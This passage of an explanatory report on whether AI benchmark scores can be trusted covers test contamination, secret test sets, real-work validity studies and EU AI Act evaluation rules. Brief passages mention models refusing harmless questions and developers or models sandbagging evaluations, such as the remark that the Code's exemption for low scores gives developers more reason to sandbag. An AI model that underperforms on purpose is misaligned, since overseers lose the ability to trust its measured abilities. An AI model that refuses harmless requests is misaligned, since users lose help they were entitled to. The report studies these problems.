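| People who can write hard items are scarce | Supported by pay data from one company |

The pay data come from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI. Esposito and Zhang analysed more than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance workers, who earned on average 15–25% more per hour for this work than in their main jobs. For the hardest quarter of tasks, this premium was about 28 percentage points higher than for the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience. Expert judgment is therefore expensive, and a benchmark maker that has to keep replacing hard items will face high costs. The data don't cover what happens to a benchmark when its maker publishes the items or the procedures.

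The equation also leaves out the main benefit of publishing items, which is that outsiders find mistakes, as the audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro showed, and makers can then repair them. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that publication may make results easier to reproduce, but in their model publication affects only the rate of loss. If it also raised $A$ from 10 to 30 in the example above, the public test would stay at 100, level with the hidden one. Evidence is needed to determine which effect is larger, and the answer probably differs between a maker with a large staff of reviewers and one with none.

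Esposito and Zhang also define "validity" narrowly in their model. A test item adds most to validity when its difficulty matches the ability of the best AI models, because it then separates them well. This is closer to a lack of saturation than to construct validity. The chest X-ray benchmark on which a text-only model beat radiologists could have high validity by this definition if it separated models well. Esposito and Zhang have a separate term for systematic bias, but they don't use it in their equations about transparency.

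Their advice on procedures is still sensible, because keeping procedures secret does not protect test items. The US government has a separate, voluntary framework for testing AI models. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to produce key documents about that framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. For AITE, NIST publishes a test plan for each task, so outsiders can at least criticise the metric.

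### Do private tests last longer?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, which found 29 of 60 text benchmarks highly saturated, seems to provide evidence against secrecy. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that makers shouldn't rely on private test sets alone to keep a benchmark useful.

The comparison is far too small to show that private tests saturate as fast as public ones. The first version of the study counted 52 public and eight private benchmarks, and the revised version counts 56 and four. If 29 of 60 benchmarks are saturated, four chosen at random will all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. So even if none of the four private benchmarks had been saturated, a simple comparison of counts would have fallen just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The study also examined the benchmarks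 at only one point in time, so it can't directly measure how fast they saturate.

More importantly, saturation is different from contamination, which is what secrecy is meant to prevent. The best models' scores can bunch together because they have all mastered the task, because the test has too few items, or because they all fail on the same hard ones, and none of this requires a leak. Contamination can also occur without saturation:

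| | Contaminated | No known contamination |
|---|---|---|
| **Saturated** | Models have memorised the same answers and all score 98% | Models have learned the skill and all score 98% |
| **Not saturated** | Some models have seen more of the answers than others, and scores vary | Scores vary with ability |

LiveBench's makers regularly replace its questions to limit contamination, but its top five scores were still within 1.1 points of each other, at about 79%, in the data Akhtar and colleagues used. They gave it a saturation index of 0.99, where 1 is the maximum. The index is that high partly because they treated 1,000 questions as if there were only about 32. With the full 1,000, it would be about 0.70, which is the threshold for high saturation. Because there was still plenty of room above 79%, better models may get clearly different scores again, so Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation.

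The study's best predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and size. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old, though chance could explain that difference. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated. More items reduce the standard error, so the same gap between two models counts for more. A maker who wants a test to keep separating models should therefore write more and harder items rather than rely on secrecy, which addresses a different problem.

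### The leak that open training data exposed

Secrecy is one way to deal with contamination. Another is for a developer to publish its training data so that others can search it for test items. In July 2026, such a search exposed a leak that the developer had missed.

A consortium of German research institutes and companies built Soofi S, an open model for German and English, with government funding. Late in the model's training, the consortium used a dataset called QA-base, which was meant to contain rephrased practice questions from 25 standard benchmarks. Shortly after the release, people examining the dataset noticed that it also contained rephrased questions from GPQA, the graduate-level science test, in English and in machine-translated German.

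The consortium confirmed this in a revised report. As Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, many benchmarks have one part for training models and another for testing them. GPQA has only test questions, but Hugging Face, which hosts it, labels any undivided dataset "train" by default. The consortium's software chose data by label, so it took the whole test.

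The consortium tracked Soofi S's scores during training and saw nothing suspicious in the training records. The model's score on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4, with no jump when the leaked questions entered the training data. That 11-point gain fell between its gains on two other tests, which were 9.0 points on science and technology questions from MMLU and 18.3 on HumanEval. The consortium concluded that a small number of rephrased questions can inflate a score slowly enough to look like real progress.

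Comparing Soofi S with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, offered a better clue. At launch, Soofi S was 9.6 points ahead on GPQA-Diamond, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). It was only 1.1 points ahead on the MMLU science and technology questions and 0.2 behind on MMLU-Pro. But it also led by 15 points on a mathematics test with no known leak, so an unusually large lead doesn't prove that a leak raised the score. Nobody has worked out how much of the GPQA score came from the leak, which would require retraining the model without the leaked questions.

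The consortium then checked the rest of QA-base and found the same fault with three other benchmarks, none of which it had used in its published results. It removed GPQA from its comparison of 16 models, recalculated the averages and released a corrected dataset. It also withdrew a group of supposedly held-out tests, because GPQA had been among them.

For future models, it will check each source against a list of approved training sets, which would have prevented this leak. It will also search the training data for sequences of words that match its tests, but this search can easily miss a rephrased question and will almost certainly miss a translated one.

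Nicolas Flores-Herr, one of the project's leaders, argues that the incident shows the value of openness, because outsiders could find the fault only in public data. He is right about the training data, because indirect probes like those used on SWE-bench Verified might well have missed this leak. Many of them look for exact wording and would miss a paraphrase.

The case is a weaker argument for publishing test items. Outsiders recognised the GPQA questions because GPQA is public, but the consortium's software could copy them for the same reason. A secret benchmark would have made the accident much less likely. Secret tests can also work alongside published training data, because NIST could search the data for AITE's hidden items without showing the items to anyone. The Decoder reports that Ellamind, a member of the consortium, confirmed Soofi S's results on test data it had withheld. Several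 of the model's builders work at Ellamind, so the same check would be more trustworthy from an outsider.

### Who must still be trusted

Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking is Broken* that a private benchmark gives its curator sole control over access, updates and scoring. They propose PeerBench, a system modelled on supervised exams for people. Many independent contributors write secret items, all models take the test in the same sealed environment, and some items are retired after each round. They have built a prototype, but the paper doesn't show that the system resists cheating.

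PeerBench combines several techniques that other makers could use separately. Two more, secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs, could protect the model as well as the test. Each still leaves somebody who has to be trusted:

| Technique | What it does | Who must still be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out set | Keeps some items from developers | Whoever stores the items, and any company that receives them during a test |
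| Refreshed items | Replaces items before they leak widely | The maker, to write new items as sound and as hard as the old ones |
| Delayed release | Publishes items after the scores | The maker and operator, until the release |
| Published fingerprint | Shows that nobody has changed the items since a given date | The maker, for the items' quality and secrecy |
| Secure enclave | Tests a secret model on secret items in a sealed part of a computer | The chip's manufacturer, and whoever checked the testing program |
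| Cryptographic proof | Shows that a particular model produced the answers, without revealing the model | Whoever confirms that this is the model on sale |

Held-out test sets differ in how much is kept secret. For part of FrontierMath, OpenAI had the questions but not the solutions. Withholding only the solutions protects a test much less than withholding both, because a company with its own mathematicians could have worked out some of the answers.

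Replacing test questions makes scores harder to compare over time. If RailDesk replaced 100 of its 500 questions each year and a new chatbot scored three points higher than last year's winner, the new questions might just be easier. The passengers' association could run last year's chatbot on the new questions if its developer still offered it. Otherwise, the association could compare the two chatbots on the 400 questions that hadn't changed, but developers would have had an extra year to see those.

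Delayed release lets outsiders look for errors, although by then a buyer may already have signed a contract based on the score. Releasing the test items also uses them up, so the maker needs enough money to write more.

The fingerprint in the table is a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to a long file. In PeerBench, contributors publish the hashes of their questions and answers before the test. When they later reveal a random sample, anyone can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the items are unchanged. A short answer, however, can sometimes be worked out from its hash. If the answer to a RailDesk question is a time of day, somebody could hash all 1,440 possible times and see which one matches. Adding a long random string to each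 answer before hashing it prevents this.

The random sample also lets outsiders check quality. If 25 of RailDesk's 500 questions had wrong answers, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them about 93% of the time. Someone other than the association would have to draw the sample, because the association could otherwise reveal its 50 best questions. Having many contributors, as PeerBench does, makes it harder for any one of them to rig the test, but more people will have seen some of the items.

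Secure enclaves could help with AITE's biggest practical problem, that developers have to trust NIST with their models. An enclave is a part of a processor that encrypts its contents so that even the computer's owner can't read them. It also signs a statement identifying the program that ran. A company could send in an encrypted model and NIST could send in encrypted test items, and both would get back only the scores. Both would first have to inspect the testing program, because a badly written one could leak items through its output. They would also depend on the chip being secure, and researchers have broken into several earlier enclaves by measuring small differences in timing or power use.

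A cryptographic proof does not require special hardware. The company publishes a hash of its model, runs the model on the test and produces a mathematical proof that this exact model gave these answers. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model. For large models, producing the proof has generally taken far more computing than running the test, so the technique is still mostly limited to small models. The company must also have the questions to run them, unless it combines the proof with another protection. The proof covers only the model behind the published hash, so Meta could have produced a valid proof for the experimental version of Llama 4 and then released a different version.

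## Whether scores predict performance in real work

Keeping test items secret can protect a score from contamination, but it can't show that the score predicts performance outside the test. Even if RailDesk consisted entirely of real enquiries that no developer had seen, travellers using a chatbot that scored 90% on it might still board the wrong train because they left out details it needed or misread its answer.

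When benchmark makers support a claim about real work, they usually do so by making the items resemble it, but fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the Oxford review of 445 papers used complete real-world tasks. Resemblance makes the claim plausible but doesn't test it. Testing it requires comparing each model's score with a result that people care about, such as journeys completed, patches accepted or illnesses recognised. If the models with higher scores also get better results, the score has some external validity, which is also expected under EU guidance for the most capable models.

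### GDPval: tasks from 44 occupations

The tasks in OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) are more realistic than those in most benchmarks. OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and picked 44 occupations with high total wages and mostly digital work. It then recruited people with at least four years' experience in those occupations (14 on average) to turn their own work into tasks.

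A task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished work the professional produced. In one task, an audio technician for a touring band has to draw a one-page stage plan showing every microphone, amplifier and loudspeaker, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. Other professionals reviewed each task at least three times. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

To grade a model, someone from the same occupation as the task reads the request and ranks two or more pieces of work without being told which came from a person. OpenAI collected three attempts at each task from each model and had three people grade each attempt. For 220 tasks, that is 1,980 comparisons per model. Each takes over an hour, so grading one model takes about a year of full-time expert work.

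The experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so their judgments depend a good deal on taste. The blinding was also imperfect, because Claude's outputs were often in the first person and Grok's sometimes mentioned Grok by name. These clues could have influenced graders who disliked or admired AI.

In the original study, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the professionals. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports 70.9% for GPT-5.2 two months later. Because ties count as successes, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%, for example 55% if a tenth of its comparisons were ties. GPT-5.2 comfortably exceeds that level, since its wins would outnumber its losses even if 40% of its comparisons were ties.

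OpenAI published the requests and reference files for the 220 tasks it graded and kept the other 1,100 tasks private. The main results therefore come from the public tasks, which later models may have seen in training.

GDPval also leaves out much of a real job. Each request gives the full context, while an employee often has to find out what the boss wants. When Patwardhan and colleagues supplied less context, the models did worse. The tasks don't involve consulting colleagues, using proprietary software or handling confidential personal data, and the model gets no feedback on a draft. The paper estimates how much time and money experts might save by trying a model first and redoing its failures, but it calculates this from scenarios rather than from observing people at work. GDPval can show that experts like a model's documents, but the paper doesn't measure whether companies that use higher-scoring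 models get more done.

The most recent results no longer compare models with professionals. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses OpenAI's tasks but compares models only with each other, on a rating scale that sets one DeepSeek model at 1,600 points. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1,857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1,856). With margins of error of about 26 points, the three are tied. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a single AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged the first version. These ratings can help someone choose between models, but they don't measure whether any model would outperform a professional.

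### Would a maintainer accept the code?

SWE-bench's items come from real software projects, but a program grades the patches that AI models submit. In an actual project, a maintainer (a programmer responsible for the code) decides whether to accept a patch. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to make that decision for AI-written patches (METR, 2026).

The maintainers came from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 issues, and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. Five models had written the patches. The oldest was a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

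The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with each other or with their predecessors. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches were accepted on 34% of issues would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

On this adjusted scale, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the test score. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have gone into the project. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The adjustment is based on only 47 patches, and METR's margins of error don't account for the small sample. The true human rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between roughly 16 and 30 points, still large at either end.

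Some rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the bug. The test scores also didn't reflect differences in code quality between models. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 issues and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality.

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected, although some SWE-bench tests are faulty. In a small check, the maintainers would have accepted a failing patch on only one of 27 issues, so this rule probably didn't distort the result much.

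The comparison is also unfair to the models because they had one attempt, while a human programmer reads the maintainer's comments and tries again. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems and doesn't claim that the models lacked the ability. The newest model in the study is more than a year old, so the 24-point gap is weak evidence about current models. The gap seemed to widen by almost 10 points a year, but that trend was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

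Some newer tests grade a code change on whether a maintainer would merge it. Artificial Analysis lists one of them, FrontierCode 2.0, a private benchmark of 132 tasks from the company Cognition. This grading is closer to real work, though a merged patch can still cause problems later.

In early 2025, METR also directly measured how quickly open-source developers worked, and found that they were slower when they used AI. The leading models could already solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own at the time, and few people would have predicted a slowdown from those scores.

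### Medical advice with a person in the loop

The medical trial by Bean and colleagues compared scores with outcomes more fully than either coding study. The chatbots achieved 94.9% alone, but people using them achieved 34.5% or less, and the trial's transcripts help explain the gap.

During the conversations, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time, a drop of roughly 26 points because they had less information. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the person's opening message left out important information. A further loss of at least 34 points came after the chatbots responded. They suggested 2.2 conditions on average, only about a third of them correct, and people were poor at picking the right one.

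The chatbots were also inconsistent. When two people described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper methods would have predicted the results of their 1,298-person trial. They first gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20%. They then replaced the people with GPT-4o, instructed to play a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants. The scenarios that were hard for simulated patients weren't reliably hard for people, though with ten scenarios per model,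 the study could have missed a modest link.

The trial ran from August to October 2024 with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, so the 34.5% figure does not measure how today's chatbots perform. The participants were also acting out written scenarios. Someone with a real headache may describe it better than they did, or may panic.

*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a later randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical students know which symptoms to mention and can judge a suggestion, so this result doesn't contradict the Oxford one. Together, the two results suggest that the same kind of tool can help some users a great deal and others not at all.

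Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors supervised every conversation and never had to stop one for the trial's predefined safety reasons. They corrected the chatbot or added something in up to six conversations. The trial took place at one hospital, was funded by Google's parent company and had no comparison group. If 3% of conversations were dangerous, a trial of 98 patients would still include none about 5% of the time, so the study can rule out frequent danger but not occasional danger.

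*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests start after somebody has turned a patient's vague complaint into a clear case. It cites a classic study in which doctors reached the eventual diagnosis for 66 of 80 patients from the referral letter and the patient's history alone. It therefore tests whether newer models ask the key questions before they give advice. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that a test's format can also make a chatbot look worse than it is at judging how urgently someone needs care.

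None of these studies repeats the Oxford trial with current models and members of the public, so it is unknown how much of the gap remains. Much of the research also doesn't observe behaviour. In *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the field, the evidence on whether people follow a chatbot's advice about symptoms came mostly from what they said they would do.

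### Getting it right every time

A model that usually does a task well may still be too unreliable to use for it. In Humanity's First Exam, introduced earlier, the five best models averaged only 85.8% when they had to get all four variants of a question right four times each.

Kelly and colleagues collected six answers to each question from each model, then calculated the chance that four of the six, drawn at random, would all be right. One wrong answer makes a big difference. With five right answers out of six, the chance is

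$$\frac{\binom{5}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}} = \frac{5}{15} \approx 33\%.$$

A family's score is the product of the scores on its four questions. A model that gets 23 of 24 answers right therefore scores 33% on that family, whereas the percentage of correct answers is 96%.

Repeating the same question lowered the best models' scores only slightly. They averaged 96.9% on a single try and 95.5% when they had to answer the same question correctly four times. Most of the fall to 85.8% came from requiring correct answers to four different questions. The 85.8% figure is the relevant one for a company whose requests differ slightly from day to day, but it understates performance for a company that sends the same request every time.

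The strict measure also separates models with similar scores on a single try. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a single try, but 29.4 points behind on the strict measure (63.0% against 92.4%). Refusals to answer harmless questions accounted for 4.4 of those 29.4 points.

People might not do better. On the questions kept in the final benchmark, a single person was right 90.8% of the time, which is lower than the single-try score of each of the five leading models. That figure slightly overstates human accuracy, because the team had dropped questions that fewer than three of four people solved. Nobody tested people on four variants four times each, so the 85.8% doesn't show that models are less dependable than the staff they might replace.

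People and models made different mistakes, however. People were most accurate on questions about images, where models were least accurate. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading a picture, for example by miscounting objects. A human checker could catch many of these errors. Letting the model think for longer helped much less with images than with text.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains why the pattern of errors matters. If a system always fails on the same tasks, a company can give those tasks to a person, but if the failures change each time, someone has to check everything. In Humanity's First Exam, the shortfall split about evenly between questions a model always got wrong and questions it sometimes got wrong. The Princeton researchers add that 90% accuracy may be enough for a tool with human supervision but far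 too little for one that works alone. Accuracy also doesn't measure how serious the errors are, and a badly formatted report does less harm than a deleted database.

Humanity's First Exam doesn't measure real work. Its makers chose questions that a model had already answered incorrectly, and each question is independent of the others. A buyer can use a score to spot unreliability in simple steps, but estimating how often a model would fail at a whole job requires testing it on that job.

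### Tests built for one use

A general score can hide how well a model does the work a particular buyer needs. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests in its Intelligence Index, and warns in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that the index "may not apply directly to every use case". In September 2026, the firm found that GPT-6 Astra scored six points higher on the index than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but about 45 rating points lower on the firm's version of GDPval (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On the usual scale, the older model would win about 56% of their direct comparisons.

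Both results could be right. On another of the firm's tests of office work, whose projects last several weeks and involve thousands of files, the new model gained about 90 points. On the GDPval tasks, it took only about half as many steps as its predecessor, which may explain its poorer results there. Although both tests look like office work, companies would draw opposite conclusions from them depending on whether they want one-off documents or someone to run a long project.

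NIST has proposed a method for building tests around a particular use. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) summarises the draft TEVV-Athlon Framework (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation), which was open for comment until 6 October. An organisation starts with its own objectives and works through four stages to design a set of events, like those in a decathlon, that each produce data on something it wants to know. The method covers everything from simple statistical models to agents.

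A rail company could use RailDesk as one of several tests of its chatbot. In another, actors could pose as confused tourists, and a third could simulate a morning of cancelled trains. The company might care most about how often the chatbot strands a wheelchair user, which would barely affect an average score over 500 questions. The company's private tests would also be unlikely to end up in training data.

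The drawback is that nobody else can use the result. If one rail company reports 85% for chatbot A on its own test and another reports 79% for chatbot B on a different test, the tests alone could explain the difference. Thirty companies would pay for 30 tests, each probably too small to detect modest differences, and outside researchers couldn't track progress. A seller that designs a custom test for its own product can also choose events that favor the product.

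The companies could keep their results partly comparable if each ran the same 500 RailDesk questions with the same settings, published that score, and reported its own events separately. They would soon learn whether the shared score predicts the local results. If it does, later buyers can skip some of the local testing.

### What a ranking can still show

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Quanta Magazine reports his view that they are fundamentally broken but fixable, and that they have driven progress anyway. In his academic work, he explains this progress by arguing that the ranking of models can be informative even when their scores aren't. A score depends on the particular questions and their difficulty, but a better method tends to stay ahead when the questions change. Because language models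 differ in how much they have been trained for a test, he and his colleagues have proposed giving every model the same test-specific training before comparing them.

The ImageNet experiment described earlier supports his view, but its new images tested the same task. Real work usually involves a different task, and the models' ranking is then less likely to hold. In November 2026, OpenAI's models took three of the top four places on the strict measure of Humanity's First Exam, but none appeared among the first 15 entries on GDPval-AA. Claude Opus 5.5, which led GDPval-AA, came twelfth of 18 on the exam.

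The medical trial is a smaller example. Working alone, Llama 3 named a relevant condition most often (99.2%), followed by GPT-4o (94.7%) and Command R+ (90.8%). In conversations with people, Command R+ mentioned one most often (73.2%) and GPT-4o least often (65.7%). Chance could explain the change in order, and three models are too few to support or refute Hardt's argument. Still, in this trial, the models' ranking when working alone would have been a poor basis for choosing one to use with people.

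A benchmark ranking is still useful for drawing up a shortlist, because a model that trails by 30 points on every relevant test is unlikely to be the best choice. A buyer who can afford to try only three models can use the ranking to pick them, but needs evidence of how they perform in the actual work to choose among them.

### Evidence for a real-world claim

How much evidence a benchmark maker owes depends on what it claims. For RailDesk, the passengers' association could make any of these claims, each of which needs more than a realistic set of questions or a high score:

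| Claim | Evidence to publish |
|---|---|
| The questions resemble real enquiries | How the association sampled them, and which enquiries it left out |
| Experts would accept the answers | Blind reviews by station clerks, who also review other clerks' answers |
| The chatbot can work unsupervised | Repeated runs, reworded questions, and a list of the worst errors with their likely consequences |
| The chatbot helps travellers | A randomised trial against what travellers use now, such as a website or the staff |
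| A higher score means more successful journeys | Scores and journey results for many chatbots, with the strength of the link and its margin of error |

The last two claims take a lot of data to support. Suppose 80% of travellers find a suitable train with one chatbot and 85% with another. The association would need about 900 travellers per chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. That trial would show which of the two is better, but not whether RailDesk scores predict success in general. With five chatbots, the correlation between scores and journey results would have to be at least 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, compared with 0.44 for 20 chatbots.

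The association should also name the chatbots, the date and the kind of traveller, because a link found among commuters in 2026 may not hold for tourists or for next year's models. It should publish the result even if the link is weak. If it can't afford a trial, it can still publish RailDesk, as long as it claims only that the questions resemble real ones. The rail company would then have to find out for itself whether people who use the chatbot catch their trains.

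## What governments require: EU law, and US and international guidance

No AI law requires the passengers' association to produce any of this evidence. The EU's AI Act regulates the companies that develop, sell or use AI, and it treats benchmarks as a way to measure their products. US and international guidance on testing is voluntary. A benchmark's quality therefore becomes a legal question only when a company or a regulator relies on its scores.

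### Benchmarks in the AI Act

Article 15 requires companies that provide high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to make them accurate and robust to an "appropriate" level, but the Act doesn't define that level. Instead, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the Commission must "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks" and other methods for measuring these qualities. This duty falls only on the Commission and is worded so loosely that it would be hard to breach. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) offers a legal analysis to help with this work, because the Act's terms don't correspond exactly to those of machine-learning research.

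Article 51 of the EU AI Act determines which general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, pose a "systemic risk" and therefore face extra duties. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and benchmarks are among the tools for judging this. As a simpler test, the Act presumes such capabilities if training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold after weighing the criteria in Annex XIII, which include benchmark results, the number of parameters and the number of users.

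Neither Article 51 nor Annex XIII names a benchmark or sets a pass mark. The Commission can supplement the benchmarks through further legislation, which would be the most direct way to give a particular test legal force. A saturated benchmark could mislead the Commission. If the best models all score 98%, a much weaker one might score 97% and seem to match them.

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, to test a general-purpose model itself. The Office can do so when a developer's documents don't show whether the model complies, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. The developer must then provide access or face a fine.

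The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. The Commission can demand the same access as the developer's own staff, including the source code and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). It can also order the developer to switch off any logging that would record the test. If the developer obeys that order, the Commission, unlike MLCommons, could run tests on the developer's computers without revealing the test items to the developer.

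The regulation covers access and the independence of outside experts in detail, but its chapter on evaluations sets no standard for the tests themselves. The Commission could use a benchmark as faulty as SWE-Bench Pro without breaking these rules. The developer would have at least 21 days to contest the result before any fine.

### What applies in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems just before most of them were due to start. The powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule:

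| Provision | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15, accuracy and robustness | Providers of high-risk systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Article 15(2), encouraging benchmarks | The Commission | Same dates, though nothing stops it from starting earlier |
| Article 51 and Annex XIII, systemic risk | Developers of general-purpose models, and the Commission when it designates one | In force since August 2025 |
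| Article 92, evaluations by the Commission | Developers of general-purpose models | In force since August 2026 |

The new dates for high-risk systems appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*, an annotated copy of the law from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Developers have until August 2027 to make general-purpose models released before August 2025 comply, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

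### What the Code of Practice expects of a test

The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them but gives little detail on how. Independent experts filled this in with a voluntary code, published in July 2025. In its safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, list benchmarks as one of several acceptable methods. (One of the vice-chairs was Anka Reuel, who led the work on BetterBench.) Before release, each evaluation must meet the three requirements in Appendix 3:

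- **Internal validity.** The results must be as accurate as possible under the test conditions. A developer can show this with a large enough sample, repeated runs, and precautions against training on test data.
- **External validity.** The results must be a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A developer can show this by documenting how the test differs from the real world.
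- **Reproducibility.** Other people must be able to get consistent results with the same data, code and settings. A developer can show this through an outside reproduction, or by securely giving the AI Office the data and code.

The last option suits held-out tests, because a developer can demonstrate reproducibility without publishing any items. The examples for external validity are much weaker. A developer could have documented that a medical exam involves no real patients, but that wouldn't have revealed the gap that the Oxford medical trial found. The examples for internal validity don't include checking each reference answer, though the general requirement surely covers wrong ones.

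The Code also requires developers to draw out a model's full abilities by matching the skills and tools of the people likely to misuse it, and to take steps to detect sandbagging. Testers should get enough time, which is at least 20 working days for most risks and methods.

Developers must send the AI Office a report with all relevant results and at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. If 10% of a benchmark's items were faulty, five random examples would have only about a 41% chance of including at least one faulty item. The AI Office can ask for more examples, and would need to if it wanted to check the quality of the items.

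### Outside evaluators and the exemptions

The developer must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model. These evaluators need relevant expertise, secure computer systems and, if they see commercial secrets, an agreement to protect those secrets. The developer can't store or analyse the evaluators' test questions without permission, which gives makers of held-out tests some protection.

"Independent" means the evaluator doesn't depend on the developer financially or in its operations or management. Samwald and colleagues don't specify whether a fee for the evaluation counts as financial dependence. The European Commission has been consulting experts on more detailed requirements for independence and qualifications.

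A developer can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when it searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second case is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed or one released before the Code.

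To qualify as similarly safe, the new model must score no higher than the older one on all relevant "light-weight benchmarks", within a negligible margin of error. The developer must also foresee no materially different risks and know of no technical change that would make the model more dangerous. The developer of an exempt model also doesn't have to give outside testers free access after release or publish a summary of the safety report.

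If an older model scored 90% on a 200-item benchmark and a new one scored 92%, the standard error of the gap is about 3 points, so a developer might dismiss the increase as noise. But the Code also calls for a safety margin that covers measurement error, which should make the exemption harder to get with a small test. To be 95% confident that the new model was no better, the developer would need it to score about 5 points lower than the old one. The Code doesn't set a figure for the margin, so the developer chooses one and justifies it to the AI Office.

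This exemption rewards low scores, which gives developers more reason to sandbag or choose unsuitable benchmarks. The benchmarks must be state of the art and the runs must meet Appendix 3, which should rule out the most obvious abuses. But a developer with several acceptable benchmarks could still leave out the one on which its new model improved.

### Who signed, and what enforcement followed

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reports that the Code had 26 early signatories in August 2025, but that Meta refused to sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* currently lists 21 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Neither Meta nor DeepSeek is on the list.

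Companies that don't sign the Code must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. Signing doesn't prove compliance, and the European Commission (2025) promised that for signatories it would focus on whether they keep to the Code.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, adds that the Office asked developers of systemic-risk models extra questions about their additional duties. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents.

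In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil-society groups and several researchers were still urging EU leaders in November to move from questions to evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results. Without that capacity, the AI Office might not notice if a developer reported a score from a contaminated or broken benchmark.

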